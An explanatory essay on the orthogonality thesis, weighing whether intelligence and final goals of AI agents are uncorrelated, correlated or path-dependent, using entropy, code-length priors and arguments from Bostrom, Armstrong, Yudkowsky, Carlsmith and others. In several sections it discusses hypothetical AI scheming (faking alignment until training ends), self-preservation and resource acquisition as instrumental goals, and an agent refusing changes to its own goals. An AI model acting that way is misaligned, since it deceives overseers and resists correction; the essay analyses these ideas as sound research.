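# Intelligence and Final Goals: Whether to Expect a Low, High or Path-Dependent Correlation

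## What a correlation between intelligence and goals would mean

The orthogonality thesis, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012, holds that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. On this view, a machine far more intelligent than any human could devote its whole existence to counting grains of sand. Most people intuitively disagree. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on Bostrom's later book, attributes this intuition to people's expectation that intelligent humans will also be wise and benevolent.

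Intelligence and goals could be correlated even if every pairing of the two is possible. A person of almost any height could have almost any weight, yet height still predicts weight fairly well. In the same way, some pairings of intelligence and goals might turn up far more often than others. Bostrom's thesis leaves open whether they do, and whether the pattern would come from intelligence itself or from the way people build intelligent things.

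### Intelligence, final goals and the thesis of 2012

In this debate, "intelligence" has a narrow meaning that puts no condition on an agent's goals. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, takes it to be something like "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, quotes two similar definitions. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and Stuart Russell considers an entity intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to get it what it wants.

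Bostrom deliberately defines intelligence narrowly, as skill at prediction and planning. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who plans his life sensibly, except that he never cares about pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought this man irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still be excellent at predicting and planning, and so intelligent in Bostrom's sense. If intelligence also required sensible goals, the two would be correlated by definition. An agent with monstrous goals would then not count as intelligent, however good it was at engineering.

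The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that "general" intelligence covers more than planning for given ends, because it includes ethical reasoning. Häggström replies that every aspect of intelligence he can think of, including ethical reasoning, would serve some goal.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means to something else, as a paperclip-making machine might want money in order to buy steel. Bostrom himself expects instrumental goals to correlate with intelligence, because self-preservation and acquiring resources are useful for almost any purpose and a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice this. Two highly capable agents could therefore behave alike for a long time while having entirely different final goals, so similar behaviour would be weak evidence of similar final goals.

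Bostrom's statement of the thesis begins: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." He then restates it with qualifiers, saying that "more or less" any level of intelligence could "in principle" go together with "more or less" any final goal.

Bostrom uses "in principle" to mean logical possibility. He adds in a footnote that it might still be hard in practice to give a superintelligent system some arbitrary goal, or a goal that respects human beings, even for someone who knew how to build the intelligent part. He includes "more or less" to allow for exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid, and can modify itself, may not remain intelligent for long.

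In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), the philosopher Stuart Armstrong says the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. He sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so elaborate that the agent would need twenty years to check what its goal was. He then defends a narrower thesis, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals. The exceptions still amount to a modest correlation. Some agents are too simple to store a complicated goal, so knowing how simple an agent is rules some goals out.

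### Possible, likely, independent

"Orthogonal" literally means at right angles, and many people with some statistics read it as "uncorrelated". That reading turns a claim about what can exist into a claim about frequencies. Cooper (2022), in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good), separates three claims that the one name has come to cover:

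- The possibility claim: almost any set of motives could accompany high intelligence, so an AI will not necessarily be friendly.
- The likelihood claim: there is a substantial chance that AI will be unfriendly, and caution is wise until people can be very confident that it won't be.
- The independence claim: intelligence and motives have almost no relationship, so that learning how intelligent an agent is gives no information about what it wants.

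In *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, Cooper, who posts as Arepo, accuses AI-safety advocates of a motte-and-bailey argument, saying they advance an ambitious claim and, when challenged, retreat to the possibility claim, which is trivially safe. Cooper maintains that arguments for the possibility claim have virtually no bearing on the other two claims, which need their own evidence.

The founding papers make it easy to confuse possibility with independence. Bostrom defines the thesis as a claim about what is possible in principle, but a page or so later he writes of "the independence of intelligence and final goals implied by the orthogonality thesis". The abstract of Armstrong's paper attributes to Bostrom the idea that goals and intelligence are independent, although the paper itself argues only that certain agents can exist or that people could build them. The EA Forum's reference entry,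 *Orthogonality thesis*, gives both readings in consecutive sentences, saying that intelligence and motivation are "not mutually interdependent" and that an agent could "in principle" combine any ability with any goal.

The stronger reading is still in use. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the thesis as biologically, psychologically and practically unrealistic, arguing that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a reasonable objection to independence but not to the possibility claim, and the paper's own statement of the thesis includes the words "in theory".

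It is hard to say how many people hold the stronger reading. Cooper ran two small polls. In the first, 14 of 16 respondents chose the option that the thesis implies no relationship, or an extremely weak one, between intelligence and final goals. Someone then pointed out that "no relationship" could mean "no strict logical implication from one to the other", which is close to the possibility claim. Cooper reworded the poll, and 10 of 13 respondents picked options that described theoretical possibility. But an early commenter on the second poll had called the absence of any statistical relationship "clearly false", which may have put people off choosing it.

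So a change of wording, perhaps along with a commenter's influence, was enough to turn a large majority for one reading into a large majority for the other, though the samples were very small. Cooper later estimated that between 20% and 80% of effective altruists who know the thesis take it to mean that intelligence and goals are independent, and such a wide range fits the evidence. The polls also covered only what readers think the thesis means, so they could not have shown whether intelligence and goals are related.

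Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in a comment on the post that "orthogonality, therefore alignment is hard" is a wrong argument, but that experts rarely make it. They add other premises, such as that a measure tends to become unreliable once somebody optimises for it. Cooper answered that the worry was about non-experts, who decide where to donate and which careers to recommend. Another reader said that, until reading the post, they had thought the thesis was the main reason for researchers' concern.

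### Putting the question in terms of probability

Correlation, independence, convergence and divergence are easy to confuse in words, but information theory can distinguish them. In a population of agents, let I be an agent's level of intelligence and G its final goal. The joint distribution p(i, g) is the share of the population at level i with goal g. The possibility claim is, in effect, that almost any combination of intelligence level and goal can occur. It leaves open how common each combination is, which determines whether intelligence and goals are correlated.

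Uncertainty about the goals of agents at one level of intelligence is the conditional entropy:

H(G | I = i) = −Σ p(g | i) log₂ p(g | i)

where the sum runs over all the goals. The unit is the bit. A fair coin toss carries one bit of uncertainty, four equally likely goals carry two, and a goal that every agent at that level shares carries none.

Mutual information is the average amount by which learning an agent's intelligence reduces uncertainty about its goal:

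I(I; G) = H(G) − H(G | I)

Here H(G) is the uncertainty about an agent's goals before anyone knows its intelligence, and H(G | I) is the uncertainty afterwards, averaged over the population. (The I outside the brackets stands for information, and the one inside stands for intelligence.) Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero exactly when p(i, g) = p(i)p(g) in every cell, meaning that the mix of goals is the same at every level of intelligence.

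With these two quantities the terms come out as follows:

- Independence: I(I; G) is zero. Cooper's definition is looser and also allows a very weak relationship.
- Correlation: I(I; G) is above zero, so intelligence gives some information about goals, whatever the form of the relation.
- Convergence: H(G | I = i) falls as i rises, so that goals become more predictable among more intelligent agents.
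- Divergence: H(G | I = i) rises with i, and the less intelligent agents are the predictable ones.

Convergence and divergence each imply a correlation between intelligence and goals, because uncertainty about agents' goals cannot change with intelligence unless the mix of goals changes too. But a correlation can exist without either. If 70% of weak agents want one thing and 70% of strong agents want another, the two groups are equally predictable, yet you can still infer a good deal about an agent's goals from its intelligence.

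Cooper mentions the possibility that goals diverge as intelligence rises but sets it aside, arguing that universally benevolent ostriches would be little help if superintelligences differed vastly in their goals. A reader objected that divergence would be important news, since it would mean that alignment gets harder as systems improve. The reader's argument is stronger, because a relation between intelligence and goals can matter a great deal even if it offers no comfort about the most intelligent agents.

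Independence also does not imply that a superintelligence would probably be unfriendly. If 90% of agents were friendly at every level of intelligence, intelligence and goals would be independent, and a superintelligence would still very probably be friendly. Disaster is almost certain only if friendly goals are also rare, for instance because each agent's goal is drawn at random from an enormous space. Bostrom remarks that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as making paperclips, than one with human-like values, and Cooper reads this as asserting a fairly strong relationship between intelligence and goals. But if the remark is equally true at every level of ability, simple goals will be common at every level, and an agent's intelligence will not help predict whether its goal is simple.

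### An example with four goals

Suppose there are only four possible final goals, A to D, and equal numbers of weak and strong agents. The figures are invented.

| | A | B | C | D | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak agents | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.36 bits |
| Strong agents | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.00 bits |
| Whole population | 0.475 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 1.83 bits |

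Before learning an agent's intelligence, an observer has 1.83 bits of uncertainty about its goal. Afterwards, the average uncertainty is 1.68 bits, halfway between 1.36 and 2.00. The difference, about 0.15 bits, is the mutual information between intelligence and goal. The correlation is modest, since learning the agent's intelligence removes roughly a twelfth of the uncertainty.

The correlation is also lopsided because goals vary more among strong agents than among weak ones, a pattern called divergence. If the observer learns that an agent is weak, guessing A will be right 70% of the time. Learning that the agent is strong leaves the observer less certain than before, with two bits of uncertainty and a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly.

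An ordinary correlation coefficient measures whether one number tends to rise with another, but goals are not numbers. "Count grains of sand" is neither higher nor lower than "calculate the digits of pi". Cooper gets around this by scoring every goal on a chosen scale, such as friendliness to humans. A finding that smarter agents have better or worse goals therefore depends partly on the scale. If A is the one friendly goal and scores 1 while the others score 0, the correlation between intelligence and friendliness in the table is about −0.45. If A is the one unfriendly goal, the correlation is about +0.45. If A's score equals the average of the other three, the correlation is zero, although the mutual information is still 0.15 bits.

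Entropy doesn't require a scale, but it does require a list of goals, and the choice of list can matter just as much. Suppose an observer cares only whether an agent has goal A, and groups B, C and D together as "something else". Weak agents now split 70 to 30, which is 0.88 bits of uncertainty, and strong agents split 25 to 75, which is 0.81. Strong agents are now slightly more predictable than weak ones, although they were less predictable when the four goals were counted separately. The mutual information is still 0.15 bits, because in this example B, C and D are equally common within each group, so distinguishing them gives no information about intelligence. Whether goals converge or diverge can therefore depend on how finely they are sorted.

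### Correlated among which agents?

All these figures describe one population. If it had nine weak agents for every strong one, and the habits of each group stayed the same, the mutual information would drop from 0.15 bits to about 0.06. Philosophers call the general difficulty the reference class problem. Alan Hájek explains in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that the probability of a proposition can change with the way one classifies it. He argues that this problem affects every major interpretation of probability, including those that do not define probability by counting frequencies.

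Humans are the most familiar reference class. Armstrong opens with highly intelligent scientists whose characters ranged from humanitarian (Darwin) to vindictive (Newton). The examples are suggestive, but he picked them by hand and they are all human. Bostrom points out that humans form a small, tight cluster in the space of possible minds. A strong correlation among people, or the lack of one, might therefore not hold across that wider space.

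At the other extreme is the class of all possible designs. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, applies the thesis to this class, so it requires only that at least one agent of the required kind exist somewhere in the design space. In the strong form, due to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, pursuing a goal also involves no difficulty beyond the computational difficulty of the goal itself. The entry adds that the thesis need not hold for every architecture. AIXI-tl, a theoretical design, can only have goals that are direct functions of its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, so a population of AIXI-tl agents would have a narrow range of goals at any level of ability.

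Unlike an existence claim of this kind, a correlation depends on how probable each design is, and the space of all designs doesn't come with probabilities. In the discussion under *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, Byrnes suggests one way to supply them: take every possible program one megabyte long, keep the intelligent ones, and ask what they have in common. This is coherent, but the weighting is a choice, and a different one could give a different correlation. Cooper doubts that one can speak of a statistical relationship at all without imagining the space filled with actual instances.

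For most practical purposes, the relevant class is the systems that people will actually build. Byrnes accepts something like "no statistical relationship" across all possible intelligent algorithms, but thinks it much less likely that an AI built by human programmers would have a goal drawn uniformly at random. He is still pessimistic about the outcome. Armstrong likewise expects a specific team, with specific methods and aims, to build the first such systems and to target a narrow range of goals, whether or not it succeeds.

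The description of the class of agents should also specify their environment. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes the claim that intelligence and goals can combine freely in any given environment from the claim that each combination is possible in some suitable environment. It offers counterexamples only to the first claim.

Once we specify the class of agents, there are three possible answers. One is that the correlation is low because prediction and planning are about equally useful for any goal. In that case, within any class worth considering, we could infer almost nothing about an agent's final goals from its intelligence.

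The correlation could also be high because of something in intelligence itself. For example, better reasoning might lead agents to revise their goals in similar ways. This kind of correlation should appear no matter who built the agents or how. It may or may not be benign, and it could take the form of divergence.

The remaining answer is that the correlation is path-dependent, meaning that its size and direction depend on how people made the agents. For example, suppose two companies have equal numbers of systems. Every system from the first company has goal A and every system from the second has goal B, regardless of ability. If 80% of the first company's systems are strong and only 20% of the second's are, an observer who pools them will find 0.28 bits of mutual information between intelligence and goals, and may conclude that intelligence leads to A. If the percentages were swapped, the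 same observer would conclude that intelligence leads to B.

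## The case for expecting little or no correlation

An engineer planning a bridge and a burglar planning a break-in need many of the same skills, because both have to predict the results of each possible action and choose the one that best serves their purpose. The case for a low correlation depends on this overlap holding at every level of ability. Bostrom writes that intelligent search for the best plan can serve any goal. If he is right, getting better at planning gives an agent no reason to change its final goals.

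### Minds without human motives

Bostrom tries to explain why so many people expect a correlation. He asks the reader to imagine an intelligent alien. Because the alien evolved, it would not be very surprising if it cared about food, temperature, injury or its offspring. If its species was social, it might also resent free-riders and worry about its reputation. An artificial mind need not care about any of these things.

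He borrows an illustration from Yudkowsky. Some old science-fiction magazine covers showed a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists treated attractiveness as a property of the woman, forgetting that it depends on the mind of the observer.

On this account, intelligence and human-like motives go together in our experience because evolution produced both. Cooper replies in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* that the same observation supports two opposite guesses. A different process might produce intelligence with different motives, or evolution (or a close imitation of it) might be the only practical way to produce intelligence, in which case human-like motives would come with it. Bostrom gives a good reason not to rely on our experience of humans as a guide to other minds, but we can't infer from it what other minds will want.

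Bostrom also draws support from David Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate action without a desire, but he says the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong.

### What someone who denies the thesis must accept

Armstrong tries to show directly that intelligent agents with strange goals can exist. He starts with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that maximises any reward signal its designer chooses. No computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong imagines asking an agent like it to design an AI that could exist in our world and would pursue some goal G. If it succeeds, the result is a design for an intelligent real-world agent with goal G, which is valid even though the agent that produced it is impossible.

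The "if" matters, because the super-agent can only find a design that is there to find. Armstrong therefore asks what someone would have to believe in order to deny the thesis. They would have to name a goal G for which all of these are true:

- No efficient algorithm with goal G can exist in the real world.
- A being with goal G and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail to design one.
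- A highly motivated human society would also fail, even with a million years and extensive knowledge of AI.
- A rich human society that badly wanted to achieve G could not do so.
- No alien society could either.
- No pattern of reinforcement learning (training by reward) could produce an efficient agent with goal G.
- No evolutionary pressure could produce one.

Armstrong says that the later claims all follow from the first, so the list is one claim with six illustrations. The fourth is the most useful because people have organised themselves around many odd goals, and it is hard to think of a physically achievable goal that no society could pursue, however motivated.

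He then considers agents that people could build. If a program has an explicit utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes), its designers can replace that function without changing the planning machinery. For other designs he suggests workarounds. People threatened with a gun will work hard at almost anything, and the threat doesn't change their intelligence. A designer could build both roles into one AI, with a simple subroutine that checks progress towards G and punishes the rest of the system for falling short.

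For superintelligent systems, Armstrong separates two ways the thesis could fail. Under "Incompleteness", no superintelligence designed by humans could have goals from certain large categories. Under "Convergence", all such superintelligences would end up with one of a small set of goals. He finds Convergence very unlikely, because designers who saw it coming would do everything they could to prevent it, and all of them would have to fail. He also asks why anyone who expects designers to fail to produce the goals they intended should expect the resulting goals to be similar. Accidents and faulty code might just as easily make goals more varied.

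Armstrong's best argument here concerns oracles, meaning systems that do nothing but answer questions accurately. Suppose someone connects a superintelligent oracle to a human-level AI with goal G. The human-level AI can ask what each of its options would lead to and take the best one for G, so the pair amounts to a superintelligence with goal G. Anyone who thinks such an agent is impossible must therefore think that nobody could build the oracle, or that its predictions would stop working for AIs with certain goals.

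Armstrong admits that his earlier point, about designers who would fight against convergence, is weaker against Incompleteness, because some kinds of goal might be possible in theory but out of reach. He also says he has not proved the thesis for agents that we could build. Cooper objects instead that even if every item on Armstrong's list for superintelligence favoured him, there could still be a strong correlation among the superintelligences that people actually make, because an oracle that could serve any goal might in practice nearly always serve the same few.

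### Paid to make paperclips

Yudkowsky's main argument, in Arbital's entry on the thesis, begins with people who have ordinary human motives. If aliens credibly offered us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we made, we would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. We would estimate how many paperclips each course of action would yield and look for one that yields many. We would also grow and eat food, because starving would reduce the number of paperclips we could make.

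Now take an agent that asks the same questions without being paid, because paperclips are what it wants. It faces the same problem as we did, so nothing about the problem should make it less competent. Yudkowsky draws a weak and a strong conclusion:

- Weak form: because making paperclips is a tractable problem, somewhere in the space of possible designs there is an agent that pursues it.
- Strong form: this agent need not be twisted, complicated or inefficient, and pursuing the goal involves no difficulty beyond the difficulty of the goal itself.

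Yudkowsky's claim allows for the difficulty of the goal itself, which excludes some strange cases. However much we were paid, we could not make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, and an agent that wanted this for its own sake would do no better.

The strong form would be false if an agent could keep wanting paperclips only because of a defect that stopped it from noticing how pointless they are and also made it worse at planning. A human paid to make paperclips would then outperform it. Yudkowsky also accepts that the strong form would be in trouble if agents had special difficulty keeping any goal except kindness, but he doesn't expect this. Gandhi would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. A paperclip maximiser would likewise refuse to become benevolent, because that would mean fewer paperclips. This argument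 doesn't settle whether better reasoning could change an agent's goals in some less deliberate way.

Yudkowsky argues that a machine interested only in paperclips would still do research, in order to make more paperclips later. He is responding to the common objection that such a machine would have no curiosity and would fall behind more inquisitive machines. If a critic can see that studying electromagnetism would help it make paperclips, a sufficiently intelligent agent can see it too.

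If the strong form of the orthogonality thesis is true, it removes one possible source of correlation, since no tractable goal would limit an agent's intelligence. But this doesn't imply that strange goals are common. Yudkowsky says explicitly that the thesis has no bearing on whether a researcher would want to build a paperclip maximiser or a kind machine.

### Code length and the frequency of goals

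The AI researcher Jessica Taylor offers a reading of the strong form that does lead to frequencies. She takes it to imply that the code for an agent is about as long as the code for its intelligence and the code for its goal put together:

length(agent) ≈ length(intelligence) + length(goal) + constant

The constant covers whatever code connects the two parts. To get from lengths to probabilities we need a prior, meaning a set of probabilities to start from before looking at any evidence. A standard choice in the theory of computation gives a program of length L a weight of 2^−L, so that each extra bit halves its probability. If the sum above is exact, the probability of an agent with intelligence i and goal g is then

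p(i, g) ∝ 2^−length(i) × 2^−length(g)

with the constant absorbed into the proportionality. This is one factor that depends only on intelligence multiplied by one that depends only on the goal. That is exactly the condition for independence, so the mutual information between intelligence and goals is zero.

For example, suppose weak intelligence takes 1,000 bits of code and strong intelligence takes 5,000, while the goal of calculating the digits of pi takes 100 bits and a more elaborate goal takes 120. Among weak agents, the simple goal is 2^20 (about a million) times as common as the elaborate one. Strong agents are far rarer overall, but the ratio among them is the same. So learning how intelligent an agent is would not change anybody's guess about its goal, and the best guess would be a simple goal in both cases.

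If final goals are independent of intelligence and short programs are more likely than long ones, human-like values would be rare at every level of intelligence, because they presumably take a lot of code to write down.

The result also depends on the sum being exact. If the elaborate goal uses concepts that a strong agent's planning code already contains, and so takes five fewer bits to specify, the simple goal is only about 33,000 times as common as the elaborate one among strong agents. Intelligence and goals are then no longer independent. Taylor expects savings of roughly this kind, which is one of her reasons for rejecting the strong form.

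### From possible to probable

In the texts that set out the thesis, Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments are about what could exist, and neither writer weights designs by code length. Yudkowsky points to the enormous size of the space of possible minds. If it takes a million bits to specify a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, and a claim that at least one of them has some property has that many chances to be true. He admits that the argument is extremely generic. It gives a good reason to expect almost any goal to occur somewhere in that space, but we can't infer from it how often people will build a machine with that goal.

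A second argument is supposed to close this gap. Goals compatible with human survival make up a tiny part of all possible goals, so an AI whose goal comes from somewhere in that space will almost certainly have an incompatible one. Cooper quotes Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, asking why we should expect to hit the target if we have no specific reason to think that we will be sampling from an extremely tiny section of a broad space.

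The argument needs a uniform prior, which gives every goal the same probability. If one goal in a million is safe, a uniform prior makes the chance of a safe AI one in a million. If the same prior applies at every level of ability, it also makes intelligence and goals independent. But there is no single way to spread probability evenly over goals. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the edge, and a straight line is drawn across the circle "at random". The problem is to find the probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle.

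- If we choose the line's two endpoints at random on the edge, the answer is 1/3.
- If we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line at right angles to it, the answer is 1/2.
- If we choose the line's midpoint at random inside the circle, the answer is 1/4.

Each method treats its options equally, but the answers differ because "at random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how the drawing is done. The same is true of a goal drawn "at random".

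A commenter on the post replied that the choice of method hardly matters, because friendly goals would be a very small share of almost any space that wasn't designed to favour them. This is the strongest defence of the argument, and it is partly right, since friendly goals are rare under a great many priors besides a uniform one. The author answered with an example from biology. Only a vanishing fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs, yet legs are common because selection favours them. The author accepts that counting provides some evidence, but gives it less weight the less it resembles how people actually train AI.

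The commenter's own numbers support much the same conclusion. Purely as an illustration, the commenter put the chance that a random superintelligent network is friendly at one in a number with thousands of digits, then raised it to perhaps 20% after training on existing data and perhaps 50% after further training. On those figures, the chance of friendliness depends almost entirely on what training does and very little on how rare friendly networks are among all possible ones.

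This fits Byrnes's reply to Cooper that programmers do not pick goals at random and that experts rarely rest their case on orthogonality alone. Besides unreliable measures, the further premises he listed include that very different goals tend to require the same resources, and that a system may learn a different goal from the one its training rewarded, a possibility the researcher Ajeya Cotra discusses.

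Another commenter was more critical, and pointed to a four-step summary that Yudkowsky wrote for the economist Bryan Caplan, which begins with orthogonality and ends with unfriendly AI as a critical problem. The commenter said that people could in principle give cars any goals too, and that this has almost no bearing on the goals cars will have. But someone else pointed out that Yudkowsky's next sentence introduces "further reasons" why the problem might be hard. Byrnes seems to be right about the experts. Orthogonality is a reply to people who think a clever machine must be kind, and estimates of how likely an unkind one is have to come from those other premises.

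### Counting networks and counting goals

Belrose and Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) is the most detailed attack on this style of reasoning. It criticizes an argument that the researcher Joe Carlsmith set out in a report on scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing its own. The argument is that an honest AI needs fairly specific goals to do well in training, while a schemer can do well with almost any long-term goal because it behaves itself until training ends. There are therefore "more" possible schemers, so training will probably produce one.

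Belrose and Pope reply with a parody of this argument. A neural network that learns a real pattern has to compute a fairly specific function, whereas one that only memorises its training examples can give any output on new ones. So there are "more" memorisers, and training should nearly always produce one.

Caballero and colleagues trained a network to add four-digit numbers, using 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers, and the count of functions that fit all 992 examples has over 430 million digits. The share of these functions that would get even half of the remaining sums right is so small that standard mathematical software rounds it to zero. The network nevertheless learned to add numbers it had not seen. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately rewarded failure on new examples and found memorising networks close to networks that generalise, but ordinary training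 does not produce them.

The parody defeats any argument that gives every function equal weight. Byrnes gave the best answer to it in a later comment, where he wrote that counting properly and preferring simplicity are "two sides of the same coin". Suppose a program has room for 20 bits. A rule that takes up 8 bits leaves 12 free to have any values, so 4,096 different programs carry out that rule. A rule that takes up 18 bits leaves 2 free, so only four programs carry it out. If we count programs (or settings of a network's internal numbers) instead of functions, a simple rule gets far more weight than a complex one. Addition is a short rule, and a table of arbitrary answers to 100 million sums is extremely long, so we should expect networks to learn addition, as they do.

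Byrnes thinks the corrected count still favours bad goals, because "pick a goal at random and pursue it" is a very short specification. If training instead found the simplest possible goal, that would be something like maximising blackness, which is no better. Good results in training would not rule out either, since an agent that can plan ahead would give the right answers whatever its goal.

Another commenter asked what counting the possible goals still adds once they are weighted by simplicity, and cited an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023). They trained a system on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right instead of collecting the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training games fixed the problem, although countless other wrong goals would still have fitted the data. A third participant insisted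 that the wrong goals far outweigh the right ones on any reasonable weighting. The reply was that the same argument would rule out many things that deep learning does well, such as following instructions in languages that instruction training did not cover.

That disagreement is about which goals training favours, so counting can't settle it. Carlsmith prefers a more modest argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so without some further argument the possibility deserves real weight. Carlsmith points out that being agnostic often means giving substantial probability to things that turn out to be false, and asks what his critics would have predicted before they knew whether networks memorise. Belrose maintains that the argument fails for anyone who rejects the rule of giving equal probability to every option. This objection seems hasty, because Carlsmith's weaker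 version concludes only that people shouldn't assume the risk is negligible. That conclusion is, however, much weaker than the near-certainty that the original count appeared to support.

Byrnes's defence is the best reply to Belrose and Pope, but it is hard to reconcile with independence between intelligence and goals. He grants that the video-game system was nowhere near capable of scheming, and that counting is negligible evidence wherever scheming isn't a serious possibility. Training would then restrict the goals of weak systems more than those of strong systems, which can fake good behaviour. If so, goals would diverge as capability rose, varying more among strong systems than weak ones.

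### Which agents the arguments cover

The arguments strongly support the claim that at least one possible highly intelligent agent could have nearly any given achievable goal. When possible designs are weighted by code length, intelligence and final goals are independent if the strong form of the orthogonality thesis is exactly right, and slightly correlated if it is only roughly right.

The arguments include little evidence about humans. Armstrong's list of brilliant scientists with very different morals suggests that the correlation among people is not overwhelming. He adds that many scientists held the conventional views of their society, which would reflect where they lived rather than how intelligent they were.

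For the systems that people will actually build, Armstrong limits the thesis to a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals, so designers must work on the goals separately. Bostrom suggests predicting a superintelligence's goal from what its makers want, if they are competent enough to give it that goal. If they made it by copying a human brain, he suggests predicting its goal from that human. Neither method uses the machine's intelligence as evidence about its goal.

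The picture of a planner with a replaceable goal may also fit these systems poorly. Belrose and Pope argue that training is unlikely to produce such a planner, because a network does better when all its parts specialise in the task. *Orthogonality is expensive*, a summary of an argument by Beren Millidge, describes complete separation of planner and goal as one end of a trade-off, with real architectures at various points along it. Yudkowsky's thesis is compatible with this, since it requires only that one suitable design be possible. But if builders choose more efficient designs in which skills and goals develop together, the thesis gives them no reason to expect the two to be independent.

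Finally, Bostrom's remark that simple goals would be easier to build than human-like values implies that the systems people build would tend to have simple goals. If work on goals takes time away from work on ability, simple goals would also correlate with intelligence. Teams that settled for simple goals would tend to have the most capable systems at any given date, even though the systems' intelligence had not caused their goals to be simple.

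## Whether understanding morality would lead an agent to act on it

Bostrom and Yudkowsky assume that an agent uses planning to achieve its final goal, not to evaluate it. Many people think this leaves out part of intelligence. A very intelligent agent would presumably be good at ethics as well as engineering, so it might work out which goals are worth having and change its own accordingly. If this happened reliably, intelligence and final goals would be strongly correlated no matter who built the agents.

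### Four claims, and who denies them

The argument from intelligence to good goals needs four claims.

| Claim | Who denies it |
|---|---|
| Some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks | Moral anti-realists |
| A sufficiently intelligent agent would discover these truths | Moral sceptics |
| An agent that believes it ought to do something is motivated to do it | Externalists |
| That motive outweighs the agent's other motives | Anyone who thinks moral motives can lose, including many internalists |

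The classic reason to doubt the third claim is Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate action without a desire. If you know that the last train leaves at midnight, you will go to the station only if you want to go home. A machine might correctly believe that torture is wrong and do nothing about it, because it has no desire to avoid doing wrong. Hume also held that facts about how things are don't imply how they ought to be, which is a problem for the second claim. If he was right, a machine could predict the world perfectly without reaching any moral conclusions.

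Internalists think that anyone who holds a moral belief is motivated to act on it. If a friend said that eating meat was wrong and then happily ordered a steak, we might doubt that they meant it. Socrates went further and argued that nobody knowingly does wrong. Müller and Cannon (2021) write in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that Kant thought more rational beings would have both better moral insight and a stronger motive to act on it.

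Bostrom's thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view that beliefs alone can't motivate an agent. Even if they can, the agent's other desires could be strong enough to override them. This objection to the fourth claim would defeat the argument even if the other three claims were true.

Häggström calls the whole package the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it, but he doesn't rule it out. Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics (the study of what morality is) accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% of the specialists would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the real figure is probably lower. A survey can't settle whether the views are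 true, but only a minority of specialists hold both.

If the package were true, goals would converge. Häggström, developing a suggestion of Armstrong's, pictures an agent's goal moving through the space of possible goals until it settles somewhere. It could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, but in only one place under the Tall Order. There could also be a moderate number of resting places. If there were sixteen, all equally likely, an observer would have four bits of uncertainty about a highly intelligent agent's goal, however many goals such agents had started with. Designers would then have to give an AI a starting goal that led to one of the better resting places.

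### Whether intelligence would find moral truths

Moral realists have a reasonable argument for the discovery claim. An AI capable of taking over the world would surely know calculus and know that no bachelor is married, and it could not have learned either through observation. If general reasoning can reach facts like these, it is fair to ask why it would not also reach facts about what is worth doing.

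One argument is that mathematical mistakes tend to produce contradictions, which a careful reasoner can notice, while a set of moral views can be consistent and still wrong. An agent that began by valuing only paperclips could make its views more coherent without getting any closer to the truth. Realists reply that reasoning can do more than remove inconsistencies, because people sometimes come to see that something matters even though none of their earlier beliefs implied it. The two sides disagree about what reasoning is, and more intelligence would help an agent discover moral truths only if it included this ability to recognise them directly.

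Parfit imagined a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, and stipulated that he has no false beliefs. The man knows that the pain will hurt just as much as on any other day, that he will be the one who feels it, and that "Tuesday" is an arbitrary label. He is therefore making no mistake that intelligence in Bostrom's sense could correct. Anyone who says that a superintelligence would not share his indifference is relying on a richer idea of rationality, which is what is in dispute.

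The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes the more practical objection that anyone who thinks intelligence and goals are unrelated in practice can't also regard education and knowledge as ways of making people morally better. In a short summary of his paper, Dung describes Aaronson's further point that very few great twentieth-century scientists supported the Nazis. Werner Heisenberg was perhaps the most striking exception. Most outstanding researchers soon left Germany and Austria and spoke out against Hitler.

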